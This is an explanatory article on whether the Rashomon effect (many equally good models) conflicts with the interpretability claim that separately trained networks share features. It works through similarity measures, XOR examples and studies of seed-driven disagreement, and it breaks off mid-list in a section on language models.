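# Can neural networks share features and still differ? The Rashomon effect and the universality hypothesis

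## What are the Rashomon effect and the universality hypothesis, and why do they seem to conflict?

The Rashomon effect occurs when many different models perform about equally well on the same task. Statisticians have used the name since 2001 and have observed the effect in linear regressions, decision trees and neural networks. The universality hypothesis comes from a younger field, mechanistic interpretability, which is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. It is the claim that separately trained networks develop the same, or closely analogous, internal parts. The two ideas seem to conflict because the first is about how much equally good models differ, and the second is about how much they resemble each other.

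### What a trained network is

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. For example, each image classifier trained for *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) takes in a photograph as a grid of pixel values, passes it through eight layers and outputs 1,000 scores, one for each kind of object in ImageNet, a large photo collection. Each layer consists of units, or neurons. A unit computes a weighted sum of numbers from the previous layer and typically applies a simple rule to the result, such as replacing negative values with zero. The units' outputs are the layer's activations, and the pattern of activations across a set of inputs is the layer's representation of those inputs.

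Before training, the weights are random. The training program runs labelled examples through the network, computes a loss (a number that grows with the network's errors) and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this many thousands of times. A number called the seed fixes the random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. Two runs with the same code and data but different seeds end with different weights.

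They often end with nearly the same score, though. The four networks that Li and colleagues trained from different initial weights correctly classified between 58.65% and 58.84% of the validation photographs. These scores don't show whether the networks reach their answers in the same way.

### The Rashomon effect

In Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, four people testify about a death, reporting the same facts but telling very different stories. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, used the title to name a common situation in data analysis where one class of functions contains "a multitude of different descriptions" with about the same minimum error.

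His simplest example is a linear regression limited to five of 30 available variables. There are about 140,000 possible five-variable subsets, and many of the resulting equations will generally come within 1.0% of the lowest error. He gives three such equations as an illustration. The first and second have no variables in common. The first and third share one, but its coefficient is −0.6 in the first and −13.2 in the third. An analyst would draw a different conclusion from each equation about which variables matter.

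Later authors turned the observation into a definition. In the version that Parikh (2026) gives in *Why are there many equally good models?*, one first fixes a class of models F, a dataset and a loss L. The Rashomon set then contains every model whose loss exceeds the best achievable loss by no more than a tolerance ε:

R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f_best) + ε }

The analyst chooses both the tolerance and the benchmark. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) measures from a reference model instead of the best one. The reference could be a flowchart that an emergency room already uses to predict how severe an injury is. The set can be large with either benchmark. For one widely used dataset on criminal reoffending, Parikh cites a count of more than 1,000 decision trees within 1% of the optimum, with substantially different structures.

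A small or noisy sample can enlarge a Rashomon set, because models can look equally good by luck. Parikh notes that this kind of multiplicity fades as the sample grows. Neural networks also have a source of multiplicity that more data does not remove, because their loss has many separate low points and the starting weights influence which one a training run reaches. Some of these low points are trivial variants of each other. Swapping two neurons in a layer, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the list of weights but leaves the function exactly the same. The neurons in a layer of k can be ordered in k! ways.

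Breiman trained one small neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, with new random initial weights each time, and found 32 distinct minima with about equal test error. He writes that each "gave a different picture". This suggests that the minima differed by more than the order of their neurons, but he does not explain how he told them apart.

A related idea is underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return any of many models that score similarly on fresh data of the same kind as the training data. Its first example is an epidemic forecast that fits two numbers to early case counts, the transmission rate β and the average duration of infection D. In the first weeks, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, and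 the data determine only that rate. With time in days, β = 0.3 and D = 10 give a growth rate of 0.2, and so do β = 0.7 and D = 2, so both settings fit the early curve. But each early case infects βD other people on average, which is 3 under the first setting and 1.4 under the second, so the two epidemics later diverge.

D'Amour and colleagues show two such fits whose predicted peaks differ by orders of magnitude. The fit the forecaster gets depends on the starting value of D in the search, an arbitrary choice that the early data can't be used to correct.

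### The universality hypothesis

Li and colleagues asked whether networks with similar scores learn radically different features that happen to perform similarly, or show "convergent learning" and arrive at largely the same features. For each unit in one network, they searched the same layer of another for the unit whose activations correlated most closely with it across the validation photographs. In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst near 0.3. They concluded that the networks share a core of features, while some rarer features form in one network and not in another.

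Five years later, in *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) extended the idea from features to the connections between them. A feature here is a property of the input that the network encodes, usually as a direction in a layer's activations. A direction is a weighted combination of units or, in the simplest case, a single unit. InceptionV1, an image classifier they studied closely, contains a family of units that respond to curved edges, each at a different orientation.

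A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. The circuit behind a curve detector is unusually easy to understand. Simpler curve detectors of similar orientation excite the detector through positive weights arranged along the shape of the curve, and those of the opposite orientation inhibit it.

Olah and colleagues stated the universality hypothesis as follows: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They called the claim deliberately speculative and their evidence anecdotal. They had found curve detectors, and detectors for boundaries between fine and coarse texture, in several image networks of different design and in networks trained on photographs of places instead of objects. They did not think that correlation studies like the one from 2015 established universality, because different features, such as a detector for fur and a detector for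 dogs' bodies, would respond to many of the same photographs. Establishing that circuits are universal would require finding matching features over several layers of several networks, and then the same pattern of weights between those features.

In the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah made the claim more strongly, saying that a network is "literally learning the same weights". Researchers still disagree about how close a match has to be. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) objects that the hypothesis lacks an operational specification, and proposes counting two networks' features as the same if a rotation of the activations lines them up.

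Features are hard to find because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. One unit in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues attribute this to superposition. A layer with n units has only n perpendicular directions but vastly more nearly perpendicular ones, so it can represent more features than it has units as long as those features rarely occur together.

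Researchers try to undo the mixing with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a second network, which they train to rewrite each vector of activations x as a sum of a few directions:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Here b is a constant offset, and d₁ to dₘ form a learned dictionary that usually has many more entries than the layer has units. A constraint or penalty in training keeps nearly all the coefficients f at zero for any one input. If a direction's coefficient is large mainly on text about tax law, for example, researchers treat the direction as a candidate tax-law feature. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues point out in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) that a direction can help to rebuild the activations without being a causal unit in the network's computation, so an accurate reconstruction is only limited evidence that the dictionary has found such units. They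 favour building interpretability into training instead.

### The apparent contradiction

The conflict can be written as three premises:

1. For many tasks, many models are about equally good.
2. Equally good models differ inside.
3. Separately trained networks are alike inside.

Two networks trained from different random seeds that reach the same accuracy are equally good models. Premise 2 implies that they differ internally, and premise 3 implies that they are alike. So either one of the premises is false or a word has different meanings in different premises.

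Premise 2 is the most questionable, because it goes beyond the definition of a Rashomon set. The definition refers only to the loss, so a set of rearranged copies of a single network would satisfy it. The phrase "differ inside" is also vague. Networks can differ in their representations, features or algorithms, as well as in their predictions, and a difference in one may not bring a difference in another. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) similarly criticizes the Rashomon literature, where authors often use a single label for distinct kinds of difference.

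The answer matters a great deal to interpretability researchers, who study the internals of networks. If those internals were arbitrary, explaining one network would help little in understanding another, even one trained with the same code and data. Olah and colleagues compare this to a world where every species had cells with completely different organelles. A general science of cells might make no sense there, and biologists might study only a few important species. Interpretability researchers would likewise have to pick a handful of socially important models and hope that these stopped changing every year. If universality held in its strongest form, they could compile something like a periodic table of visual features.

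Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, call the prospects for interpreting large models "dire" if universality and a companion hypothesis about the geometry of data are both false. But universality could also be partly true. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) distinguishes strong universality, in which representations converge, from weak universality, in which networks converge on similar algorithms but encode them differently. If only the weak version holds, even a complete understanding of one model may not carry over to others.

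### Two meanings of "feature"

In much of the Rashomon literature, a feature is an input variable, such as a patient's age or a genetic variant. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) defines a model's reliance on a feature as the change in loss when random draws replace that feature's values. In Parikh's credit-scoring example, scrambling a measure of external risk raises the loss of a set of boosted decision trees by 18%. A logistic regression with comparable accuracy relies instead on the burden of revolving debt, and scrambling that variable raises the regression's loss by 23%.

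The curve detector is a different kind of feature because the network computes it. An image classifier's input variables are pixels, and every classifier in a comparison receives the same ones. So "equally good models rely on different features" can be true of columns in a credit table while "separately trained networks share features" is true of directions in a layer. The meaning of "features" doesn't depend only on the field, though. Two sections after introducing the Rashomon effect, Breiman uses the word for functions of the predictor variables, which is close to the interpretability sense.

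Distinguishing input variables from features weakens the contradiction but does not remove it. If two networks respond differently to the same change in an input variable, something inside them must differ. They may have different features, or they may have the same features but different readouts (the weights that turn a layer's features into the output).

### Models that exist and models that training produces

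The premises also cover different collections of models. A Rashomon set contains every low-loss model in its class, including those that no training run would reach. Olah and colleagues set the weights of a curve-detection circuit by hand and got a close imitation of the trained one, and a whole network built that way would belong to the set if its loss were low enough. Universality concerns only the networks that training produces. Training, which gradually adjusts small random weights, might reach only a small part of the Rashomon set. If the networks in that part resembled each other, a large and varied Rashomon set could coexist with a high degree of universality.

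Not every paper makes this distinction. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) describes a Rashomon set as a set of models trained on the same data, which leaves out models that exist but were never trained. The distinction also does not explain away all the evidence for differences. Breiman's 32 minima came from training runs, and D'Amour and colleagues deliberately study the models that practical training procedures return. Universality is the broader claim in another respect, because a Rashomon set holds the model class, data and loss fixed, whereas Olah and colleagues expect analogous features across architectures and tasks.

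The two literatures have also tended to study different kinds of problem. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, ties the Rashomon effect to noise, meaning that the same inputs can have different outcomes. Her example is predicting manhole fires in New York. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, and she allows that the effect may be weaker on problems like that. The early evidence for universality came from such photographs. But image classifiers can also be underspecified. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 that differed only in their seed. All scored close to 75.9% on ordinary test photographs, but their accuracies varied much more on some kinds of corrupted image.

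## At what levels can two networks be the same?

Equal accuracy, as in D'Amour and colleagues' 50 classifiers, is only one way two networks can be the same. Networks can match at four levels: the predictions they make, the representations they assign to their inputs, the features they contain, and the algorithm they follow. An algorithm here is the sequence of intermediate quantities and operations that leads from input to output, described without reference to the weights that implement it.

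### Predictions

The weakest kind of match is equal loss or accuracy, measured by subtracting one network's score from the other's. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) point out in their survey, *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, that a single number per model hides finer differences in behaviour.

A stricter standard is that the networks give the same outputs on the test data. The usual measure is disagreement, the share of test inputs for which the two networks predict different classes. Accuracy limits disagreement only loosely. Suppose two classifiers each misclassify 24.1% of photographs, roughly the error rate of D'Amour and colleagues' classifiers. They disagree on none if they make identical mistakes, and on 48.2% if they never err on the same photograph. Researchers use the term predictive multiplicity for disagreement on individual inputs among models with about the same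 overall performance.

The strictest standard is that two networks give the same output on every possible input, which no test set of photographs can establish. Klabunde and colleagues warn that two networks may agree on a test set because its inputs are easy, and that unfamiliar inputs tend to amplify their differences.

Outputs are simple to compare because they have a fixed meaning. For example, the score for "dog" is in the same place in both networks. Hidden units have no fixed order or meaning, so researchers comparing representations must decide which differences to ignore.

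### Representations

Two networks can compute the same function from different representations. Suppose networks A and B both add two numbers, y = x₁ + x₂. A has two hidden units that copy the inputs, (x₁, x₂), and its readout weights are (1, 1). B has hidden units that compute (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂), and its readout weights are (1, 0). Given the input (3, 2), A's hidden units have the values (3, 2) and B's have the values (5, 1), but both networks output 5.

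Two networks can also have the same representation and compute different functions. Network C has the same hidden units as A but the readout (1, −1), so it outputs 1 for the same input.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) give the general form of the first case in *Not all solutions are created equal*. Their network is linear, with input weights W₁ and readout weights W₂, so its output is W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden activations from W₁x to QW₁x but leaves the output the same, because Q⁻¹ and Q cancel. Network B is network A after this change, where Q has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1).

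When an invertible linear map turns one representation into another, the two are linearly equivalent. Some measures of similarity treat linearly equivalent representations as identical and others do not. To define the measures, let R be a table of activations with one row per input and one column per unit, and let R′ be the same table for a second network. Four measures are common:

- Linear predictivity. One fits the linear map W that best predicts R′ from R. The score is R² = 1 − ‖R′ − RW‖² / ‖R′‖², where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries and each column has a mean of zero. A score of 1 means perfect prediction. The score can depend on which network predicts the other.
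- Procrustes alignment. One looks for the rotation or reflection Q that brings the two tables closest together. The distance that remains, ‖RQ − R′‖, is the measure, and zero means a perfect match.
- Centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each network, one builds a table S of the similarity between its activations for every pair of inputs, usually their dot product. After centring both tables, one multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the products, which gives ⟨S, S′⟩. The score is ⟨S, S′⟩ / √(⟨S, S⟩⟨S′, S′⟩), which lies between 0 and 1.
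- Model stitching. One joins the early layers of the first network to the late layers of the second, with a small trainable layer between them to convert the activations. The measure is how much accuracy the combined network loses compared with the second network.

The table below shows which transformations leave each measure's score unchanged. "Yes" means that two representations count as a perfect match if they differ only by the transformation in that column.

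| Measure | Reordered units | Rotation or reflection | Uniform scaling | Any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear predictivity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Procrustes alignment | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| CKA, with dot products | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Stitching, with a linear stitching layer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Networks A and B illustrate these differences. The map between their representations is a reflection and a uniform scaling by √2. Linear predictivity and CKA are therefore both 1, and a linear stitching layer can convert one representation into the other without loss. Procrustes alignment leaves a distance of about 41% of the size of A's representation, which falls to zero if one first scales both representations to the same size.

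Suppose another network has the hidden units (x₁, 10x₂) and the readout (1, 0.1). It also computes the sum and is linearly equivalent to A. But if x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated and vary equally, its CKA with A is only 0.71, because the second unit now dominates the similarities between inputs. Rescaling a single unit can therefore be enough to bring CKA below 1.

Unlike the other measures, stitching depends on which parts of a representation the second network uses. A network whose only hidden unit is x₁ + x₂ predicts only half of the variance in B's representation, but it stitches into B perfectly because B's other unit, x₁ − x₂, has a readout weight of zero. Klabunde and colleagues note that stitching requires extra training, which can make the results unstable.

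Researchers disagree about whether a similarity measure should ignore every invertible linear map, as Klabunde and colleagues describe. Supporters argue that the next layer could undo any such map without changing the network's behaviour. Critics reply that training is sensitive to these maps. They add that when a layer has more units than there are test inputs, such a measure would treat all full-rank representations as equivalent, so a perfect score would mean very little.

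### Features

A high score for two whole layers doesn't show that their individual features match. To test that, one can match units or directions by their correlations, as Li and colleagues did. One-to-one matching uses each unit or direction only once and averages the correlations of the pairs. Reordering the units or multiplying each by its own positive constant leaves this average at 1, but rotation can lower it. With uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, the best pairing of A's units with B's has an average correlation of 0.71, even though their CKA is 1.

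Whether A and B therefore have different features depends on what counts as a feature. If only single units count, x₁ and x₁ + x₂ are different features. If any direction counts, both networks contain x₁ and x₁ + x₂, since x₁ is half the sum of B's two units.

The network's design can help decide between these views. *Understanding AI from the Inside* distinguishes layers where individual units have a special status from layers where they do not. If a layer replaces each unit's negative values with zero, rotating the activations before that step changes the result, so the units are meaningful axes. Transformers, the standard design for language models, also have a residual stream, a running total that each layer reads from and adds to. No operation on this stream singles out individual units, and features may lie in any direction. The rotation criterion from *Polymorphism Is Rotation* therefore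 suits the residual stream better than a layer whose units are meaningful axes.

When features can lie in any direction, researchers must choose candidates before matching them, and they often use the dictionaries of two sparse autoencoders (SAEs). *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that SAE training is sensitive to the SAE's initial weights. Two dictionaries may therefore fail to match even when the networks' features do.

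Two networks can also have the same features but represent them differently. For example, a layer with two units could represent three features, only one of which is ever active at a time. One network could place the first and third features in opposite directions, while another places the first and second in opposite directions. The networks share all three features, but no linear map turns one representation into the other. Superposition can therefore lower a linear similarity score even when two networks share every feature.

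### Algorithms

XOR is a function of two binary inputs that outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. A network could compute it as a + b − 2·AND(a, b) or as OR(a, b) − AND(a, b). The results are the same for all four possible inputs:

| a | b | AND | OR | a + b − 2·AND | OR − AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

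Suppose the first network has hidden units (a, b, AND) and readout (1, 1, −2), and the second has hidden units (OR, AND) and readout (1, −1). Both have a unit for AND, but only the second has one for OR. Their representations are not linearly equivalent. The second network's hidden units can be predicted perfectly from the first's by a linear map, because OR = a + b − AND. In the other direction, R² is only 0.64, because the second network's hidden units have the same values for the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0).

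To test which algorithm a network follows, researchers intervene on its activations. The test uses two inputs, which *Parasite Features* (2026) calls the base and the source. It goes as follows:

1. Choose an intermediate quantity in the proposed algorithm, such as AND, and the part of the network that is supposed to hold it.
2. Run the algorithm on the source input and record the value of that quantity.
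3. Run the algorithm on the base input, but substitute the recorded value, and note the output.
4. Make the same substitution in the network, by copying the activations of the chosen part from the source run into the base run.
5. Compare the two outputs.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the network's output agrees with the algorithm's. A score of 1 for every quantity means the network responds to the substitutions exactly as the algorithm does. By this test, two networks follow the same algorithm if both align with it.

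Both XOR networks normally output 1 for the base input (1, 0). Replacing the AND unit's value with its value for the source input (1, 1) changes the first network's output to 1 + 0 − 2 = −1 and the second's to 1 − 1 = 0. The same feature has a different causal effect in the two networks, so its use differs. This difference is visible only in the exact outputs. If outputs above 0.5 count as "yes" and all others as "no", both networks give "no" after this substitution, and their results also agree for every other substitution of AND.

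A network can also align perfectly with more than one algorithm. In the first XOR network, a + b − AND equals OR for every input, so a researcher who may intervene on directions as well as units could treat this combination as the network's OR variable. Changing it while holding AND and a − b fixed affects the output exactly as the formula OR − AND predicts, so the network then aligns with both algorithms.

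Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found such ambiguity in a trained network even when they tested only groups of whole neurons. They trained a small network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR perfectly. They then proposed two algorithms and searched every subset of neurons for those that might encode each algorithm's intermediate quantities. Both algorithms aligned perfectly with the network, each in several places. The network was tiny and its task unusually simple, but the result shows that passing the causal test does not rule out a rival algorithm. Before concluding that two networks follow different algorithms, researchers should check that neither network also passes the test for the other's algorithm.

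### Which level constrains which

The XOR example also shows why a claim of "same features, different algorithm" must specify a layer. Both networks take a and b as inputs. One network's hidden layer keeps a and b and adds a AND b, while the other's computes a OR b and a AND b. The networks have the same features at the input, but they combine them differently, so their features differ at the hidden layer.

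Different combinations of the same features can sometimes give the same result. For example, two larger networks could both have the hidden units (a, b, AND, OR), one with the readout (1, 1, −2, 0) and the other with (0, 0, −1, 1). Both compute XOR correctly for all four inputs, yet setting the OR unit to zero would affect only the second network. The readouts agree because the features are redundant, with a + b always equal to OR + AND. Without this kind of redundancy, two different linear readouts of the same features could not agree on every input.

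The table below lists which kinds of match guarantee others.

| If two networks have the same... | must they have the same... | Answer | Reason or counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| loss | outputs on the test data? | No | They can make mistakes on different inputs. |
| outputs on the test data | outputs on all inputs? | No | They can differ on inputs that the test leaves out. |
| outputs on all inputs | representation? | No | (a, b, AND) and (OR, AND) both give XOR but are not linearly equivalent. |
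| representation at one layer | outputs? | No | The hidden units (x₁, x₂) give a sum with readout (1, 1) and a difference with (1, −1). |
| representation, up to a linear map | features? | Depends | Yes if any direction can be a feature. No if features are units, as in A and B. |
| features at one layer | representation, up to a linear map? | No | Two networks can arrange three features differently in two dimensions. |
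| features at one layer, and outputs | algorithm? | No | (a, b, AND, OR) gives XOR with two different readouts. |
| algorithm | outputs? | Yes | This holds for every input on which both networks follow the algorithm exactly. |
| algorithm | representation? | No | One network can have an extra hidden unit with a readout weight of zero. |

The third row has exceptions. A linear identifiability theorem shows that, for some kinds of network and under extra conditions, networks with equal outputs must have linearly equivalent representations. Klabunde and colleagues observe more generally that if two networks give different outputs for the same inputs, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the whole difference.

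*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) looks for a closer link between representations and algorithms. It treats a network's circuits, its representations and researchers' interpretation of it as separate descriptions. It defines when two interpretations are equivalent and proves that representation similarity can describe this equivalence. The counterexamples above don't contradict this result, but they mean that it must depend on a particular measure of similarity and definition of equivalence.

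### When two circuits are the same

Real circuits are messier than these examples, and researchers may want to compare them in ways that the four levels leave out. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five axes along which components of two language models can correspond:

- Functional: they perform the same function, wherever they are in the model.
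- Positional: they are in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth.
- Developmental: they appear at a similar point in training.
- Relational: they interact with other components in the same way.
- Configurational: they occupy a similar region or form a similar geometric structure in the space of weights or activations.

The functional and relational axes are closest to the level of algorithms, and the configurational axis overlaps with representations. Position and development describe where and when a component forms, so two networks could differ on both and still follow the same algorithm. Trott thinks functional correspondence is probably the only one that is strictly necessary. The others can strengthen the case that two components are the same.

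He tested two of the axes on attention heads, the components that let a transformer draw on earlier words or word fragments (tokens) in a text. A 1-back head attends mainly to the previous token. He studied Pythia, a family of open language models, at four sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine seeds of each. At 16 points during training, he ran every model on sentences from ten English stories and calculated the average share of attention each head gave to the previous token.

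In models of all four sizes, the heads tended to develop strong 1-back attention after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens. Trott found that the models' curves of maximum 1-back attention over training had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between models of different sizes. However, curves that rise at about the same time will correlate highly even if they differ in detail. The larger models developed 1-back attention slightly earlier and reached a higher peak.

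The heads' position was less consistent. In the smallest model, for instance, they tended to form in layer 3 with some seeds and in layer 4 with others. Finding the head in one network therefore indicates roughly when it is likely to form in another, but not exactly where.

Trott identified the heads by their attention patterns and did not test how they affected the models' predictions, so the study doesn't establish functional correspondence. In the terms used for XOR, he showed that each network has a similar component, but not that the networks use it in the same way.

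### Strong and weak universality

The levels also help clarify what the universality hypothesis claims. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) divide the hypothesis into two versions. Under strong universality, the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Under weak universality, models share underlying principles, but each implements them in somewhat arbitrary features and circuits.

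Chughtai and colleagues trained small networks to combine elements of a mathematical group, such as two successive reorderings of five objects. The networks consistently used one general method, but the specific components that carried it out varied with the random seed. The researchers took this as compelling evidence for the weak version of universality and against the strong one.

This division differs slightly from the one in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, where the strong version requires the representations to converge. Two networks that arrange the same three features differently in two dimensions could satisfy the first definition of strong universality but not the second. The survey reports that support for strong universality usually comes from representational similarity measures, and that recent studies found those results fragile. A low score on such a measure may be evidence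 against shared representations without ruling out shared features.

### Two ways to reconcile the claims

There are two main candidates for how the Rashomon effect and universality could both be true.

The first explanation is that networks share features but use them differently. At some layer they encode the same properties of the input, but their readouts or later layers weight those properties differently. The two XOR networks with hidden units (a, b, AND, OR) do this and still produce equal outputs. Different readouts can also produce different outputs, as in networks A and C. If this explanation is right, features should match well between networks, but removing a matched feature should have different effects. Whether networks share all their features depends partly on how a feature is defined, however. *Understanding AI from the Inside* requires a feature to be causally relevant to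 the concept it encodes. An unused OR unit would then not count as a feature, and the networks would no longer share all their features. Testing the explanation therefore requires identifying features by what they encode and measuring their use separately.

The second candidate is that networks share an algorithm but implement it with different features, representations and weights, as in weak universality. If so, researchers should find that the networks align with the same algorithm under causal intervention, even where their features match poorly.

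Both explanations could be partly true, perhaps for different tasks or layers. But only the first directly accounts for predictive multiplicity, because different readouts of the same features can give different answers. Networks that follow the same algorithm exactly must give the same answers, so if two networks disagree on an input, at least one has departed from the shared algorithm there.

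## How much do equally accurate networks disagree in their outputs?

Equally accurate networks often disagree on a substantial share of inputs. Among the 50 image classifiers that D'Amour and colleagues trained with different seeds, the average pair disagreed on 16% of ordinary test photographs, about a third of the maximum possible at their accuracy. The same set of models can look much less consistent by measures other than pairwise disagreement.

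### Ambiguity and discrepancy

Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, proposed two measures. Both compare a baseline model h₀, usually the most accurate one available, with a set S of competing models whose error rate is at most ε higher. Ambiguity is the share of examples on which at least one competing model disagrees with the baseline. Discrepancy is the largest share on which any single competing model disagrees with it. For n examples:

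ambiguity = (1/n) × (number of examples xᵢ where h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ) for some h in S)

discrepancy = the maximum, over all h in S, of (1/n) × (number of examples xᵢ where h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ))

Ambiguity is the share of examples, such as people, whose prediction depends on which model someone chooses. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change if a single competing model replaced the baseline.

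Marx and colleagues illustrate the difference with 100 examples of XOR, 25 for each pair of inputs. No linear classifier can get all four pairs right, and the best ones each get one pair wrong:

| x₁ | x₂ | Correct answer | Model a | Model b | Model c | Model d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

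All four models are 75% accurate, and any two disagree on 50 examples, so the discrepancy is 50%. But at least one model disagrees with the others on every example, so the ambiguity is 100%.

Two models can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so discrepancy is at most twice the baseline's error rate plus ε. In the XOR example, this limit is 2 × 25% + 0 = 50%, and the models reach it.

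Ambiguity can be higher than the disagreement between any two models because it grows with the number of models. Suppose three models each misclassify 2% of a two-class test set, and none of their errors overlap. Any two disagree on 4% of the inputs, but the ambiguity is 6%. With 50 such models, the ambiguity would be 100%, even though each model would still be 98% accurate and each pair would still disagree on 4%. An ambiguity figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the number of models is also reported.

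Measured disagreement also depends on how researchers find the models. Marx and colleagues studied linear classifiers that predict whether a person will be rearrested, using records of 5,380 people. For each person, they searched for the most accurate classifier that reversed the baseline's prediction, and checked whether its error was within one percentage point of the baseline's. Among all linear classifiers within this tolerance, the ambiguity was 44% and the discrepancy 17%. They then trained 1,100 linear classifiers in a standard way, varying only the penalties on large coefficients. In this pool, the ambiguity was 10% and the discrepancy 7%.

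The larger figures cover the whole Rashomon set, while the smaller ones cover only the models that one training method produced. Researchers can't compute the full Rashomon set for neural networks, so they generally have to rely on pools of trained models.

### Which random choices cause the disagreement?

In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella and colleagues separately tested three random choices: the initial weights, the order of the training data, and dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training. For each, they trained pools of 100 networks in which only that choice varied. In a fourth type of pool, all three varied.

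They repeated this for five datasets and four batch sizes (the number of examples used in each weight update). Three datasets were tables of numbers: sound measurements of spoken letters, small images of handwritten digits, and artificial waveforms. For these they used networks with two hidden layers of 256 units. For the other two, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs of ten kinds of object), they used a 20-layer image network. From each pool they kept the networks whose accuracy was within a set tolerance of the best network's, and varied that tolerance from 0.1 to 3 percentage points.

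On the tabular datasets, varying the initial weights usually gave the widest range of accuracies. For spoken letters at the smallest batch size, accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points when the initial weights varied and 0.9 when dropout varied, with almost the same means (86.2% and 86.3%). With a wider spread, fewer networks come within a given distance of the best, so varying the initial weights often produced smaller Rashomon sets. Adding models to a set can never lower its ambiguity, yet these smaller sets tended to have higher ambiguity.

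The size of a Rashomon set therefore doesn't measure its diversity. A pool of 100 networks with identical predictions would form the largest possible set and have an ambiguity of zero. The experiment doesn't show why initial weights matter more than data order or dropout. One possible reason is that runs with the same initial weights tend to learn similar functions.

The pattern was weaker for images. On Fashion-MNIST, ambiguity was typically below 20%, and it was similar whichever random choice varied. On CIFAR-10, it reached about 50%. The CIFAR-10 networks misclassified only about 14% of images, so two typical ones could disagree on at most about 28%. The 50% figure is higher because it comes from comparing many networks at once. The study used a different kind of network for images, so its results can't show whether images themselves reduce the effect of initial weights.

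On several datasets, nearly all the networks agreed on most inputs and disagreed on a small group of them. On the two image datasets, they disagreed on a broader range of inputs.

### What attribution maps compare

Two networks can also make the same prediction by relying on different parts of the input. Apicella and colleagues tested for this with attribution maps, which score each input variable's relevance to a prediction. They compared pairs of networks that predicted the same class for the same input, and calculated what fraction of the highest-scoring variables the two maps shared. In a 64-pixel digit image, the top 25% is 16 pixels, so two maps that share 12 of them overlap by 75%. Two random selections of 16 pixels would overlap by 25% on average.

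On the tabular datasets, networks with different initial weights generally overlapped least, and those that differed only in data order or dropout overlapped more. This gap was smaller for images.

This evidence is about how networks rely on input variables, not their internal features. Networks A and B from the previous section both compute x₁ + x₂, but have different hidden units. A small change in either input changes both networks' outputs by the same amount, so an attribution map based on such changes would be the same for both. Networks A and C have identical hidden units, but C computes x₁ − x₂, so a change in x₂ has opposite effects on their outputs. Comparing attributions therefore isn't enough to determine whether two networks share features.

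Three of the four attribution methods in the study depend only on how a network's output responds to its input. The fourth, layer-wise relevance propagation, traces relevance back through the network's weights but still scores input variables. Apicella and colleagues caution that low overlap does not prove that the causal mechanisms differ. Different attribution methods can also produce different maps for the same network, so a map partly reflects the choice of method.

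### Where language models agree and diverge

Comparing only final answers can miss disagreement. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) shows that models with identical yes-or-no predictions can still assign conflicting probabilities to the same case. This matters for language models, which output a probability for every possible next token.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared these probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If two models assign probabilities p(s) and q(s) to each possible next token s, the divergence is

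KL(p, q) = Σ p(s) log( p(s) / q(s) )

The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and one model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 while another gives them 0.6 and 0.4. Both models favour the same token, but the divergence is 0.23 (using natural logarithms).

The researchers used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with five seeds for each size. The seed affected both the initial weights and the training batches. They measured the divergence between seeds at many points in training, on a text sample of 4,662 tokens, and found four phases:

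1. Until about step 16, all the models give nearly equal probability to every token, and the divergence barely changes.
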